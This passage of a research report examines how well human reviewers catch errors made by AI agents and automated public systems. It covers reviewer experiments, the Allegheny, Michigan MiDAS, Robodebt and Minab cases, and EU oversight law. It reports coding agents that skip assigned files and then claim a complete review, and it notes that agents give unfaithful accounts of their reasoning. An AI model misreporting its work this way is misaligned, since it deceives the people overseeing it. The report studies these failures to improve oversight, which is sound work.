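| Time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

People using the new interface found errors about 40 seconds faster, but they made only two more correct judgements out of 48. When they missed an error, their confidence in the wrong answer was more than a point higher. In an office, this could itself cause harm, because a caseworker who feels sure has less reason to ask a colleague.

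With only 12 participants, all of these estimates are rough. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the study doesn't rule out a large improvement. The interval for confidence, from 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero. Participants could also use the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have narrowed the gap between the two interfaces. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life.

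*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Its tool, VibeTrace, draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram and marks failed actions in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about ten recorded runs, using the diagram for half and an ordinary text log for the rest. They got 95% right and took 44 seconds per question with the diagram, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the log.

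The two findings are compatible because the tasks were different. Yan and colleagues asked specific questions, such as where an error was or what had caused it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants had to work out for themselves whether anything was wrong. A good diagram seems to help people answer a question they already have. If somebody asked the caseworker which pay period step 1 had recorded, she could probably find out in seconds, but a diagram wouldn't prompt her to ask. The red marks wouldn't help either, since step 1 finished without an error message.

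### When the trace is false

In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues filled in the checklist from the agent's own reasoning, a weakness that any real version might share. If the agent wrongly stated that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick beside it. The researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence.

Most traces similarly mix records of what happened with the model's own account of it, which can be wrong. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which coding agents skipped some of the files they had been told to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The agents' reports would therefore have misled a reader in more than half of all runs. Shin found the same kind of mismatch in the file-opening experiment.

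An agent may also fail to mention a problem because it hasn't noticed it. In another test that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers made tools return faulty results. Agents flagged the fault in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59% when it returned a wrong but plausible value. A doubled income is plausible, so a trace without a warning would be weak evidence that the income was right.

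A log kept by the surrounding software is better evidence of what an agent did than the agent's own summary, because the software records each action as it happens, regardless of what the agent later writes.

The text can also be wrong about why the agent did something. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it describes what led the model to its answer. A language model produces explanations the same way it produces any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they will be faithful. Mitchell and colleagues list unfaithful stated reasoning and reports that conceal failures among the difficulties of overseeing agents. In Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a developer estimates that his agent is wrong about its own reasons a tenth of the time, and sounds confident even then. That is one person's impression, and he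 could only count the cases he had noticed.

Reviewers can't tell from a log whether a stated reason is true, because the log records which file the agent opened but not why the contents led to a particular answer. To test the reason, someone has to change what it refers to and rerun the step. Suppose the benefits system's explanation is that it took the claimant's income from his payslip. If the recorded income stays the same when a tester swaps in a payslip with a different amount, the explanation is probably false.

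Even a completely truthful trace can describe a mistake. For example, step 1 might wrongly enter the amount on the payslip as weekly income, and the trace would accurately record that entry.

### Evidence in plain view

Automation bias is easiest to study when reviewers have everything they need to judge a case, as radiologists do when they have a mammogram in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

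| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table somewhat overstates the harm of bad suggestions, because good suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. The researchers also made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how well they work with a real product.

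The radiologists had to spot individual wrong suggestions from a system that was otherwise right. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied whether physicians would notice a system that was getting worse. The 48 physicians in their randomised study classified heart sounds with help from an AI system that became less and less reliable. Their performance declined along with the system's, even at stages where they were more accurate than the system.

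The figures come from *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely's (2026) commentary on the study. The researchers lowered the system's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. They can't have been following the system blindly at the end, because it was always wrong by then and they were still right more than half the time. But just six of the 48 physicians mentioned the system's decline without being prompted, and a direct question raised the share who reported it to no more than 37.5%. Schlicker and colleagues also found that the physicians' confidence fell faster than their trust in the AI. Some may have blamed themselves or thought that the cases had become harder.

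One group had to classify each sound before seeing the system's answer. This technique, called *cognitive forcing*, is meant to make people think for themselves. It didn't help, and in the final stage this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The study had too few physicians to show that forming a view first is harmful, but the result is a reason not to rely on this technique alone.

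Neely notes that the study tested a single skill in a laboratory, that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that the system failed much more abruptly than most real systems would. In the final stage, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues. This may have made the task more confusing, in which case some of the decline was not caused by trust in the AI.

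### What a day of reviewing does

Participants in most of these experiments worked for an hour or less. People who use agents in their jobs have to review them day after day, and they develop shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who regularly work with coding agents. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. They mainly reviewed the finished code, and relied on four assumptions to save time:

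- The agent did what its plan said it would do.
- Code that passes its tests is correct.
- A quick look at the output and the agent's explanations will reveal any problems.
- It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects.

Seeing every step can be of little help to reviewers who lack the knowledge to judge what they see. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month before. He had reviewed every line, and "they looked legit". Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

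Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Developers find it slow to read code they didn't write, and agents produce a lot of it. After each correction, they feel they have to review everything again because the agent may have changed other parts. How closely they review also depends on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line for serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. Their tasks were also fairly small, so the study provides little evidence about how people review an agent that has worked alone for a day.

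Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. An agent asks its user for approval so often that she stops reading the requests closely, which is known as *approval fatigue*. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep her skills and her knowledge of the situation up to date, so she is less able to recognise a serious mistake when it makes one. Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants. Mitchell and colleagues add a newer concern that, because developers train models on human feedback, the next model may learn the mistakes of tired or deskilled reviewers.

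Each step of this argument is plausible, and research on older forms of automation supports several of them. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its evidence about agents comes from early studies and users' own reports. It gives good reason to expect reviewers' abilities to decline, but doesn't estimate how much or how quickly.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a simulated reviewer who tires to compare a system that refers five actions a day for human review with one that refers five hundred. In the simulation, the second system looks safer but has the worse outcome, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. The paper also reports that real people who labelled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately on which were risky (kappa = 0.52). An office that wanted to refer only the risky cases would therefore first have to settle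 what counts as risky.

Reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved too many requests, even though each made just 12 decisions in about 20 minutes and had little time to tire. Half of the requests were harmful, so a perfect reviewer would have approved 50%. Those who saw only a short description approved 73%, and those who saw the full log approved 60%. In everyday use, harmful requests are presumably much rarer, and people who have seen hundreds of harmless ones may approve the next even more readily.

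Attention may fade after a single success. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the study of overconfident reviewers that Wang and colleagues cite, had 36 people use a coding agent for six short programming tasks each. In some tasks, the agent's code visibly failed automatic checks. In others, it contained a *silent defect*, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The second result comes from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

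### Errors reviewers couldn't see, and errors they could

An error can get past a reviewer because nothing she has contradicts it, or because she doesn't find or act on the evidence that does. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in all 71 tasks with a silent defect, which shows where their reviews broke down:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Fixed the defect | 28 |
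| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |

In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not have revealed it.

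Participants missed the defect in 43 tasks. In 34 of these, they never produced any evidence of it, and in the other nine they had the evidence but misread it or couldn't repair the code. In every case they had the complete code and the full list of requirements, and could run any test. Most of them made extra checks, but didn't check the right requirement. They usually didn't realise this, and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the 43 tasks.

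Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks exposed the defect, and they were better at recognising it. Practice may explain some of this improvement.

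These programmers, the radiologists and probably most of the physicians had enough information to find what they missed. The caseworker with only the letter could not have found the misread payslip, and a reviewer is in the same position when the only record of a step is a false summary by the agent.

When an error gets through, an office can ask whether a careful, knowledgeable person with plenty of time could have found it in what the reviewer was given. If the caseworker had only the letter, the answer is no. Training her, giving her fewer cases or adding a second reader would achieve little, because she needs the payslip. If the payslip was in the file and she never opened it, or opened it and overlooked the pay period, adding documents could make matters worse by giving her more to read. The office should instead find out how many cases she had that day, whether anything prompted her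 to compare the pay periods, and whether she knew that some employers pay every two weeks.

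## What happened in public systems when the error lay upstream of the reviewer?

The example of the benefits office and the fortnightly payslip is invented, but governments have made very similar mistakes. Michigan and Australia demanded money from claimants because a computer had spread their wages over weeks in which they hadn't earned them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff who could see the underlying records often went against risk scores that a software fault had distorted. In 2026, a US missile hit an Iranian school after military planners had, according to press reports, relied on data that were years out of date.

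### Allegheny County: wrong scores, correct records

When somebody phones Allegheny County's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to *screen in* the call, which means sending a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave its call workers a statistical tool that works in four steps:

1. Look up the family's history in the county's databases, including earlier welfare cases and criminal records.
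2. Estimate, for each child, the probability of removal from the home and of another call to the hotline.
3. Turn these probabilities into scores from 1 to 20 and show the worker the highest.
4. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, label the case a "mandatory screen-in". The worker then needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

In the first step, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so part of a family's history could be left out of the calculation. The other steps worked normally and produced a score that looked like any other. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were much too low or too high.

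*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with scores recalculated later, using data on 11,802 calls from 2015 to 2017. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Workers also investigated cases that should have been labelled mandatory at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

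Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those that shouldn't have had the label. Some of the families wrongly given the label may have needed an investigation anyway, since a case that should have scored 17 is still high-risk. For scores below the top range, there was no clear sign that workers corrected overestimates.

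The workers could do this because they still had the caller's account and could open the county's records themselves. Those records contained the family's correct history even when the tool's query had returned zero. Like the published flight procedure in Canedo's simulator tests, the records were a source that the fault couldn't affect. The workers had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether later recruits would do as well.

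The study doesn't show that workers recognised particular scores as wrong. The screen-in rate for cases that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71% after the tool was introduced, so workers didn't ignore it altogether. But they could have produced much the same pattern by giving the records more weight than the score, without ever noticing a conflict. Their decisions also didn't expose the fault in the database queries. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered it if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, but might also have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

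The recalculated score is also only an estimate of risk. Social workers' findings from visits to the families give some independent support. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they opened a welfare case for more than half of the families whose risk the tool had underestimated, and for 15% of the others. Because the study looked back at ordinary work, it can't separate the effects of the records, the training and the freedom to disagree. It is still the best field evidence that people with independent information can catch upstream errors.

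### Michigan: investigators with the same averaged wages

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find and punish fraud. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), described how it worked:

1. Compare the wages that employers reported for each quarter with the benefits paid in that quarter.
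2. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, divide the quarter's wages equally over its 13 weeks.
3. Flag claimants who seemed to have had wages and benefits at the same time, and send them a questionnaire.
4. Decide whether they had committed fraud, using fixed if-then rules called *logic trees*.
5. Send the notices and collect the money, if necessary from tax refunds and wages.

Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Step 2 spreads her earnings evenly, at $500 a week for all 13 weeks, so she appears to have worked the whole quarter and hidden it. The total is correct, and every later step is consistent with it.

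Step 4 was also faulty, because fraud requires intent and MiDAS had no way to assess it. The system classified a case as deliberate deception if the claimant didn't answer the questionnaire within 10 or 14 days. It did the same if she ticked "I needed the money" as her reason for believing she was entitled to benefits, even if she denied giving false information. The penalty could be four times the overpayment.

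The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud cases in which nobody had appealed. The final figures come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Original decision | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved by the computer program | 40,195 | 85% (about 34,200) |
| Flagged by the program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% (about 9,900) |

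A higher error rate of 93% appears in many accounts. It comes from an earlier review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), that covered only some of the cases.

The gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how many errors the investigators prevented, because the cases they received may have differed from the rest. The reviewers also overturned every fraud finding that rested on an unanswered questionnaire, and the US Department of Labor had found that most of the intentional-fraud cases it examined were automatic decisions of this kind. These blanket reversals probably account for much of the 85%. Claimants could also still owe money after a reversal. According to the state, most of the reversed cases involved people who had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud.

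Even the division into two groups is uncertain. The review put 64% of its cases in the computer-resolved group, but the agency had estimated in an earlier lawsuit that only about 14.8% of fraud findings might have been automatic. In one claimant's case, an employee opened the files and the system closed them about four hours later, but another employee swore that she had decided the case herself.

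Still, reviewers reversed nearly half of the findings that had gone to an investigator. Interim figures in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) help explain why. They cover 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, of which the agency had reversed 6,872:

| Reason for reversal | Share |
|---|---|
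| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| A hearing office had sent the case back | 0.5% |

In the first three groups, which make up about 94% of the reversals, staff seem to have decided without the information that mattered. An investigator who saw $500 a week couldn't tell from that figure which weeks the claimant had worked. She could ask the employer for a weekly breakdown, but the agency said employers were often hard to persuade.

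Staff also applied the same logic trees as the computer, so their involvement didn't necessarily add new evidence or a different way of judging it. In another case the court described, an examiner found a woman guilty of fraud and his manager approved the decision. She hadn't answered the questionnaire, but the agency had sent it to an address where she probably no longer lived, and a later notice to the same address had come back as undeliverable. An unanswered questionnaire looks the same in a file whether the claimant ignored it or never received it. She won her appeal two years later.

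Averaging did sometimes leave a visible mark. One notice stated that a claimant had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. Somebody who knew about the formula might have recognised this as an average and asked for the real amounts. (The claimant later admitted fraud when settling her debts in bankruptcy, so the identical figures don't prove that she was innocent.)

One of the companies that worked on MiDAS had recommended automation partly because the agency's staff were reluctant to find people guilty of fraud. Given the results, some of that reluctance may have been sound judgement. The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In 2020 the court found strong evidence that the system's procedures had denied people due process. But it refused to let the claimants sue as a group, because the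 system's faults and the amount of human involvement had varied too much from case to case.

### Robodebt: an average in place of an investigation

Australia's Robodebt scheme also spread wages over the wrong weeks, but on a larger scale and without an investigator. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a government regulator's summary of the official inquiry, explains that the scheme was meant to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010. The system took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it equally among the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared each fortnight. It treated the difference as undeclared income and calculated a debt.

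For example, a student might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then nothing while she studies and receives benefits. Her annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. She correctly declares no earnings for the 13 fortnights when she receives benefits, but the system would calculate $13,000 in undeclared earnings. The tax record and her declarations are both accurate. The error comes from assuming that she earned the same amount every fortnight.

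Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the inquiry, wrote in Austaxpolicy that this assumption is unlikely to hold for people who don't work standard full-time hours. Students are especially likely to be affected, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

For years before Robodebt, the department had compared tax records with declared income, but had treated a mismatch only as a reason to review a file. According to the inquiry's account, reproduced on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), it picked the roughly 20,000 files a year with the largest and most suspicious discrepancies, and a compliance officer checked each one for relevant information. Robodebt removed this routine check and treated the average as evidence of a debt. The inquiry's head, Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in a preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report*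 (2023) reprints. The Michigan court similarly accepted prorated wages as a tool for investigating overpayments, but not as the sole basis for a finding of fraud.

A lawyer's commentary in IDM, *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, sums up the inquiry's main message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The earlier compliance officers could at least look for evidence beyond the averaged income. But Michigan's experience suggests that a reviewer would have helped little if she had seen only the averaged income and the resulting debt. She would have needed the payslips for each fortnight, or the authority to drop the case without them.

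A lack of information also doesn't fully explain why Robodebt lasted so long. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government continued to raise debts solely from averages until November 2019. By then it had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the inquiry's finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Only the people in charge could abandon the method, although reviewers with better files could have caught individual errors.

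### Minab: what is established and what is alleged

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children killed, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

The US military itself has made very little public. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that at least one US missile had struck the school, but that the administration had not directly accepted blame or released the results of its investigation. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the results until after the November elections. The Pentagon still hadn't published them by 26 November, the date of O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

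The main official finding made public is from a United Nations fact-finding mission. In September, the mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the strike and that the strike was a war crime (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

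Journalists, relying mostly on unnamed sources, have reported the rest of the chain of events. By their account, US intelligence had recorded the site as an Iranian naval facility, and the building later became a school. An analyst noticed changes there in 2019 and flagged them, but the note didn't reach the people choosing targets because the systems weren't connected. Cohen also reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that databases carried warnings that intelligence about possible targets was badly out of date. His sources say senior commanders bypassed these warnings because they were in a hurry to supply targets for the start of the war.

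| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The United States carried out the strike | A preliminary US assessment, described by unnamed sources; the UN mission's "reasonable grounds" |
| The information about the site was out of date | Unnamed sources in several news reports |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | Unnamed sources quoted by Cohen |
| Targeting staff never saw the 2019 note | A Los Angeles Times report, summarised by The Decoder |
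| Over-reliance on AI contributed | Press reports and critics; others blame people |

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that public information showed a school. But people who had only the old information, and didn't compare old and new images, had little reason to doubt that the site was military, like the caseworker who had only the letter. Commanders who saw a warning that the data were old had a reason to stop, even though the warning didn't identify the building as a school. Both accounts can be true, since different reviewers could have seen different things.

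The role of AI is the least certain part. The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combined radar signals, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, and proposed which units should strike a target and how, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These reports don't show that either system selected the school. The sources who spoke to Semafor blamed people, not AI, for the strike. US Central Command declined to comment when reporters asked in March whether AI had played a part, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

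An outdated record could have led to the same strike without any AI. The more plausible concern is that people couldn't keep up with the speed of the targeting. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep pace. However, the strike on the school came about an hour after the bombing began, so somebody had probably chosen the target before the war. The number of strikes that day is therefore weak evidence of how long anyone spent checking this one.

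### What the cases can and can't show

In Allegheny, Michigan and Australia, an early step produced a wrong number and later steps processed it as designed. If the press accounts of Minab are right, an outdated record passed through the targeting process in a similar way. In every case, evidence against the error existed or somebody could have asked for it: the county's own records, weekly payrolls, fortnightly payslips and recent satellite images. Allegheny's call workers routinely used such evidence. Michigan's investigators often didn't have it, and Australia's Robodebt scheme removed the person who would have looked for it. At Minab, people may have had warnings and chosen to go ahead anyway. If so, a fuller file would not have stopped them.

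These cases can't show how often human review fails. Michigan, Robodebt and Minab became famous because they did serious harm, while nobody holds an inquiry when staff correct the same kind of mistake. Hindsight also makes the decisive warning easy to pick out, but a commander may have seen many warnings about old data, most of them for sites that hadn't changed.

The Allegheny case, by contrast, is known because the county disclosed the fault and worked with the researchers. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that such faults are common and that openness about them is rare. A county willing to be open may also train its staff better and give them more freedom to disagree, so its results could be better than a typical agency's.

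The cases also do not isolate the effect of giving reviewers more information, because Allegheny and Michigan differed in their staff, their rules and the kind of judgement required, as well as in the records that people could open. The Michigan figures compare decisions with and without an investigator inside one agency, but the agency would have had to assign cases to investigators at random to measure what they contributed.

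## What does the law require a human reviewer to be able to see and do?

Most rules on human oversight call for a reviewer who understands the system and can overrule it, but they specify much less about what she must see of an individual case. California's rule is the most explicit on this point. It calls for her to analyse any relevant information besides the system's output, but it covers only businesses. None of the rules discussed here sets a minimum detection rate, so a reviewer could satisfy them all and still miss most errors.

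### What the AI Act covers, and from when

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for *high-risk* AI systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so the benefits workflow would very probably count. Some requirements apply to the *provider*, which develops the system, and others to the *deployer*, which uses it. The benefits office is a deployer, and also a provider if it built the workflow itself.

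These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 (law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It moved the starting date for benefits and most other high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a deadline of 2 August 2030 for older systems meant for public authorities.

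One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. A standard on human oversight is in draft and was open for public comment until 7 October.

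The Act also leaves out some automated systems. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce an output, which ordinary hand-written rules don't do. So it probably wouldn't cover Michigan's fixed if-then rules or Robodebt's averaging formula, although both did the kind of harm that oversight is supposed to prevent. EU data protection law doesn't have this gap, because it applies to any automated processing.

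The draft guidelines, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), don't let a provider take a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Under the draft, a narrow procedural step, such as reading payslips, might be exempt on its own, but it loses the exemption if the complete system influences key aspects of a high-risk decision. This resembles the rule suggested earlier, which bases a step's tier on the most serious decision that depends on it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

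### Information about the system, and about the case

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance".

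Article 14 does not explicitly require an overseer to see the inputs or intermediate results behind a single decision. One can infer such a duty, since the caseworker can't detect a dysfunction in step 1 if she sees only the output of step 5. But the office could reply that it detects dysfunctions another way, for instance by having specialists check a sample of cases against the payslips. The draft standard seems to allow for this. Its table of contents, which the German standards body DIN published as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists three categories of oversight: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. The most defensible reading is that somebody in the office must be able to see the payslips, though not necessarily the caseworker who approves the letters.

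Three other articles deal with information, and each would help her a little:

- Article 13 requires instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, where appropriate, the input data it expects. If the provider knows that step 1 assumes weekly pay, the instructions should mention it, and a caseworker who has read them would know when to ask for a payslip. Instructions can't warn her about a fault that nobody has noticed.
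- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. The logs serve to identify risks and to monitor the system over time. Helping a reviewer to check one case is not among the listed purposes.
- Article 26 makes deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. It also makes them ensure that input data under their control are relevant and representative. The fortnightly payslip was both, so this duty wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

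Six months is a short time to keep records for a benefit that may run for years. If a claimant notices after seven months that his payments are too low, the office may already have deleted the record of how step 1 read his payslip. He could argue that the system's purpose required the office to keep it longer.

The Act has much more specific rules for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and nothing comparable for decisions that stop somebody's income. Logs of biometric identification must include the input data that led to a match and the names of the people who verified it. Two people must also separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

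*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls falls short of what Article 12 requires when people and AI systems work together, because it doesn't capture the many failures that come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. An ordinary record of the input would be enough to expose the misread payslip. But to find out later why the caseworker missed the error, the office would also need a record of what she opened.

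### Competence, time and power

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely.

Awareness is a modest requirement. Article 14 also mentions tools that help people interpret an output, but these tools can lead to worse decisions. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. The clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

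Neither article mentions time. An office that allowed thirty seconds per letter might break the general duty to make oversight effective, but no clause specifically forbids it. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time, and the draft standard has sections on reaction time and overload, so the final standard may be stricter than the Act's wording.

Reviewers can also have the formal power to overrule a system but little practical ability to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In other organisations, reviewers are free to object but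 have different priorities. In field experiments with 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals, which the EDPS also cites, participants showed no preference for an AI system's fair recommendations over unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

The EDPS uses these cases to question several assumptions behind oversight rules:

- A system will hand over the cases it can't deal with.
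- Explanations help people notice errors.
- A reviewer with formal authority will use it.
- People can make up for a defective system.
- A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor proposes that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that the system is deciding by itself. It offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law, but the Court of Justice had already reached a similar result in a case about credit scores.

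### When an earlier score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, each with safeguards. An organisation that puts a person at the end of the process can argue that the decision is no longer solely automated and that Article 22 therefore doesn't apply.

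SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, made a version of this argument. It scores how likely people are to repay a debt and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained the method only in outline. It treated the details as a trade secret and said that the banks made the decisions.

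In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled against this view (case C-634/21). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Court was worried that if the refusal alone counted as the decision, the woman could demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

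The judgment is closely relevant to upstream errors because the Court treated the step that determined the result as the legal decision, even though another organisation carried out that step and a person might act after it. A bank employee who receives a low score is in much the same position as the caseworker with the letter. She can refuse to follow the score, but she has neither the data nor the calculation behind it, and if she almost always follows it, her approval adds little.

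How strongly a reviewer must rely on a score remains unclear. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the applicant's score was low. But agreement by itself is weak evidence of strong reliance, because a reviewer who carefully checked every score against the applicant's documents would also nearly always agree if the scores were good. It is more informative to ask what information the reviewer had, apart from the score, that could have led her to a different answer.

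A second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), concerns what the affected person may learn. A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into that result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

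An explanation of this kind could expose the misread payslip. Suppose the claimant earns €800 every two weeks, and the office tells him that it counted €800 a week and would have paid him more if his income had been €400 a week. He would see the mistake without knowing the regulations or reading a log. But the right to an explanation protects him only if he uses it.

### Britain, California and Singapore

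Three other governments have tried to describe what makes a person's involvement real.

| | What it expects | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
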